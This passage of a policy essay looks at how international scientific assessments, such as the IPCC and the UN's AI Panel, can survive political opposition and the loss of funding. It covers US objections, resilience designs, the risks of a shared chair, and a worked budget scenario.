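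Governments are deadlocked over whether all three reports should be ready for the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris climate agreement that next ends in November 2028. Dozens of governments want them to be ready by then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are the most vocal of those that want the reports on impacts and on limiting climate change to come later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under discussion in October. The last of the three reports would appear in September 2028 under the fastest timetable and ten months later, in July 2029, under the slowest.

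Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that some countries were clearly obstructing the work because late reports would suit them, but that some of the complaints about inclusion were legitimate. Kenya's IPCC representative argues that researchers in developing countries need more time to complete and publish studies before the cut-off date. A government that wants delay for other reasons can make the same argument, and other delegates can't easily tell which governments are sincere.

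The IPCC's member governments also discussed its procedures at their March 2026 session. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they generally agreed that the procedures worked well, but they could not agree on a date. The IPCC kept its consensus rule when it reformed other procedures after 2010, so a few members can still block a decision that most want.

Jim Skea, the IPCC's current chair, kept the assessment going by asking governments to approve the work one year at a time. Authors could keep drafting because the rival timetables did not diverge until 2027. This approach nearly failed in October 2026, when a meeting in Addis Ababa ended without a timetable or a budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting describes a "serious funding crisis".

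On 4 December, the governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off talks on the timetable until March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes the IPCC's announcement that work on all planned reports can continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called it "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

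The UN Panel is better protected against this kind of obstruction because its members can publish without any government's agreement. But the complaint about inclusion applies even more strongly to a report that experts write in a few months. An AI assessment's organizers could announce the cut-off date for new research a year ahead and pay for translations of important studies in languages its authors don't read. Governments with a real grievance would then have less to complain about, and other governments would find it harder to use the complaint as a pretext.

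### The vote against the UN Panel and the American case

When the General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025, no government asked for a vote. The US could have asked for one. That same day it demanded a vote on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states and lost 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

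The US objected six months later, when the Assembly voted on appointing the 40 members. It asked for a recorded vote on 12 February 2026 and lost 117 to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) lists Paraguay as the other opponent, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

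Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, accused the UN of going well beyond its mandate with the Panel, and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The worry behind her remark is reasonable, even though the Panel only writes reports and can't dictate anything. Many people credit the IPCC's fifth assessment with informing the temperature goal in the Paris Agreement, so an assessment that recommends nothing can still help bring about international commitments. American companies make many of the leading AI models and would bear much of the cost of any rules, yet the US has one vote in an Assembly where it had just lost by 115 votes.

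Lovelace also said the US would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The Panel has two Chinese members, one Russian and two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Members have promised not to take instructions from governments, and the three Chinese and Russian members cannot dictate the text on a panel of 40. But the Panel has not published a rule on how many objections it takes to remove a passage, so outsiders cannot check how much influence any small group has.

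Her most persuasive complaint is that the choice of members was "non-transparent". António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said that two UN agencies and the UN's technology office had reviewed the candidates, but that doesn't explain why these 40 people were chosen over the rest. The UN could publish how it applied its criteria without naming anyone it rejected. This would answer one of the American objections and help the next group of applicants.

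The AI Safety Report has also lost American support. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the US had declined to back the second edition, and that Bengio had confirmed this. The report came out anyway because it does not need any government's signature.

Trump's position on AI risk shifted during the autumn. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the US far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation".

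None of this suggests that the US will start supporting the UN Panel. But a government that accepts some guardrails has to decide where to put them, and its officials can use a finding without endorsing the body that published it. An assessment should therefore keep sending drafts and briefings to governments that have withdrawn. Governments that leave also sometimes return. The US has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, since the 1980s, and in 2025 it announced that it was leaving again.

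### Critics who want the assessment to succeed

Not everyone who objects to an assessment is an opponent. According to the United Nations, Britain's delegate at the February meeting urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those rules. Tucker and colleagues asked for much the same in July. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, but joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel.

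A practical test is to ask what change would satisfy the critic. Britain and Ukraine each named one, and the Panel could adopt Britain's without anyone else's approval. Lovelace objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", so it is unclear whether the US would accept a panel that the UN had chosen differently, but the Secretary-General could easily ask.

If an assessment answers its friendly critics promptly, a hostile government will find fewer allies. Many governments that might replace a departing funder will first want to know whether the complaints were justified.

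### Five designs for survival

The table compares arrangements that could keep an assessment going after a government turns against it.

| Design | What it preserves | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The right to publish under an official name | The budget, since a mandate may not oblige anyone to pay |
| Mixed funding | Salaries and travel when one donor leaves | Everything, if several donors leave together |
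| Several host institutions | Some of the staff, and copies of the files | Speed, because scattered staff take longer to agree |
| Members from dissenting countries | Their expertise and their contacts with officials at home | The government's support |
| National reports that can stand alone | Evidence for ministries if the joint report is late | A shared judgement of that evidence |

The UN Panel has a stronger mandate than the AI Safety Report. A General Assembly resolution created the Panel, and two votes against the appointments were not enough to block them. The Report depends on a British commission and on Britain's promise to provide a secretariat until someone else does. A future British government could end both without consulting anyone.

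The terms of all 40 Panel members end on 11 February 2029, so the Panel would have no members if governments delayed the next round of appointments. The Assembly could avoid this by staggering the terms and replacing about a third of the members each year. This would mean a vote every year, but each vote would put fewer seats at risk.

Having many donors did not fully protect the IPCC, because one of them had supplied almost a third of the money. An assessment should limit each donor's share and ask for payment in advance. A notice period for withdrawal offers limited protection. Countries must give a year's notice to leave the 1992 UN climate treaty, but Carbon Brief reports that the US had stopped paying towards the treaty's running costs before it announced its exit.

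Private donors can fill such a gap quickly. The businessman Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists agreed to cover the American share of the climate treaty's budget, which is typically about 22 per cent. Similar offers to an AI assessment would need more scrutiny, because many of the people rich enough to make them have money in AI companies.

Having several hosts limits the damage when one withdraws. The IPCC usually divides each working group's support unit between the home countries of its two co-chairs, so the unit's work could continue after NASA withdrew. The AI Safety Report has its secretariat at a British institute and some of its writing staff at Mila in Canada, but Britain pays for both.

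The US is leaving two of the several UN bodies that provide staff for the UN Panel. One is the United Nations University, which provides the Panel's three editing and drafting staff and is on the list in Trump's January withdrawal order. The other is UNESCO, which provides part of the secretariat. The order came five weeks before the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, so it probably wasn't aimed at the Panel. The Panel should still find out how much American money pays for those posts.

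Members from a dissenting country can stay if they serve in a personal capacity, as everyone on the UN Panel does. Kumar and Palmer took their seats although their government had voted against the appointments. Members in this position may need help with travel costs, and perhaps with legal costs if politicians at home attack them. The co-chairs should also be ready to present their report by video at the next Global Dialogue, because it is in New York and the US might deny them visas. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened negotiators with the loss of visa rights if they backed a plan to cut shipping emissions.

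National reports are a fallback if an international assessment stalls. If the IPCC doesn't finish its report in time for the stocktake, De Pryck expects governments to rely on other sources, such as the UN Environment Programme and the International Energy Agency. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, warned Carbon Brief that the gap would also let in "so-called science". Hostile governments can write national reports too, as the US did in 2025 with its Department of Energy's sceptical climate assessment. National AI reports would be easier to compare if they used the same confidence terms as the international assessment and stated where they disagreed with it.

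### One chair for two assessments

Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. If he fell ill, resigned or lost a government's confidence, both would be affected at the same time.

Governments mainly need one working assessment at all times, and for that purpose it is much safer for two assessments to have separate chairs than to share one. Suppose that any chair has a 10 per cent chance of having to step down in a given year. If the chairs are separate and the two risks are independent, the chance that both assessments lose their chair in the same year is 1 per cent. If they share a chair, it is 10 per cent. Sharing does reduce the chance that at least one assessment is disrupted, from 19 to 10 per cent.

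Losing its Chair would harm the AI Safety Report more than losing a co-chair would harm the UN Panel. The UN Panel would still have Maria Ressa as co-chair, whereas the AI Safety Report's Chair chooses the writers and is ultimately responsible for the text. The report needs a named deputy who already has access to the drafts, contracts and advisers, and who can sign it off without waiting for a new appointment. The deputy should come from a different institution from the Chair's and should not sit on the UN Panel.

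A shared chair also gives Bengio's critics a reason to dismiss both reports. It does make the two reports less likely to contradict each other by accident, but appointing a deputy would keep most of that benefit.

Other experts who work on both assessments also make the two reports less independent, though to a lesser degree. The secretariats could compare their lists of contributors in an afternoon and publish the names that appear on both. They could then make sure each headline finding has at least one author or reviewer who had no part in the other assessment. They don't need to ban overlap, because some subjects have very few specialists.

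### A worked case: the largest funder leaves six months before publication

Suppose an AI assessment costs $6 million a year and is due out on 1 May. One government pays 40 per cent of the budget and provides the office for all 20 members of the secretariat. On 1 November, after an election, the government stops paying and closes the office.

The last six months should have cost $3 million:

- $1.8 million for staff, at $15,000 a month each
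- $500,000 for translation and publication
- $400,000 for meetings and travel
- $300,000 for outside reviewers and fact-checkers

The other donors will still pay their 60 per cent ($1.8 million), which leaves a gap of $1.2 million. A new host needs perhaps four months to sign contracts and hire people, so a new secretariat would start work in March. The table shows what each design would preserve if it were the only protection.

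| Design in place | What survives | What governments have on 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 million and some unfinished drafts | Probably nothing official |
| Legal mandate | The members' right to publish | A short report that the members edited themselves |
| No donor above 20 per cent, and a reserve of three months' spending | The whole budget, but no office | A nearly complete report, if freelance editors can start quickly |
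| Two hosts with ten staff each | Half the secretariat and all the files | The summary and the most advanced chapters |
| Members who serve in a personal capacity | The departing country's experts | Better chapters on that country's companies, if anyone can publish them |
| National reports that can stand alone | Several countries' own findings | Separate reports, with no joint conclusions |

With two hosts, the assessment loses ten people but saves $900,000 in salaries over six months, which cuts the gap from $1.2 million to $300,000. Moving the last meetings online could cover most of the remainder. The remaining staff would have to drop the chapters that need the most work and list them in the report as postponed.

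The limit on each donor's share matters most after publication. With a 20 per cent limit, the six-month gap is only $600,000. A reserve of three months' spending is $1.5 million, so $900,000 would be left on 1 May. The shortfall would continue at $100,000 a month, so the assessment would have nine months to find new donors. If the departing government had paid 40 per cent, the reserve would have shrunk to $300,000 by May and, with a shortfall of $200,000 a month, would have run out six weeks later.

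No single design in the table reliably delivers a complete report on time. Combining a mandate, two hosts and a limit on donors probably would, because somebody could publish, half the staff could keep working, and there would be money to replace the rest. The reserve takes longest to build. Saving $1.5 million would take five years if the assessment set aside 5 per cent of its budget, or $300,000, each year, so a new body should ask its first donors to fund the reserve at the start.

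On the first day, the remaining staff should copy every draft, review comment and declaration of interests to a server that the departing government does not control. In the first week, the co-chairs should tell the other governments how much money is missing and which chapters are at risk. They should also invite the departing country's experts to stay and offer to pay their travel costs, which would total $24,000 for six people at $4,000 each.

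The co-chairs will also have to decide what to cut. They should cut review of the headline findings last, because a report that appears after a political row will get more hostile readers than usual. Cutting translation would save money but shut out many of the governments whose support the assessment now needs. If an AI company offers to pay the missing $1.2 million, the co-chairs should refuse and publish a shorter report.
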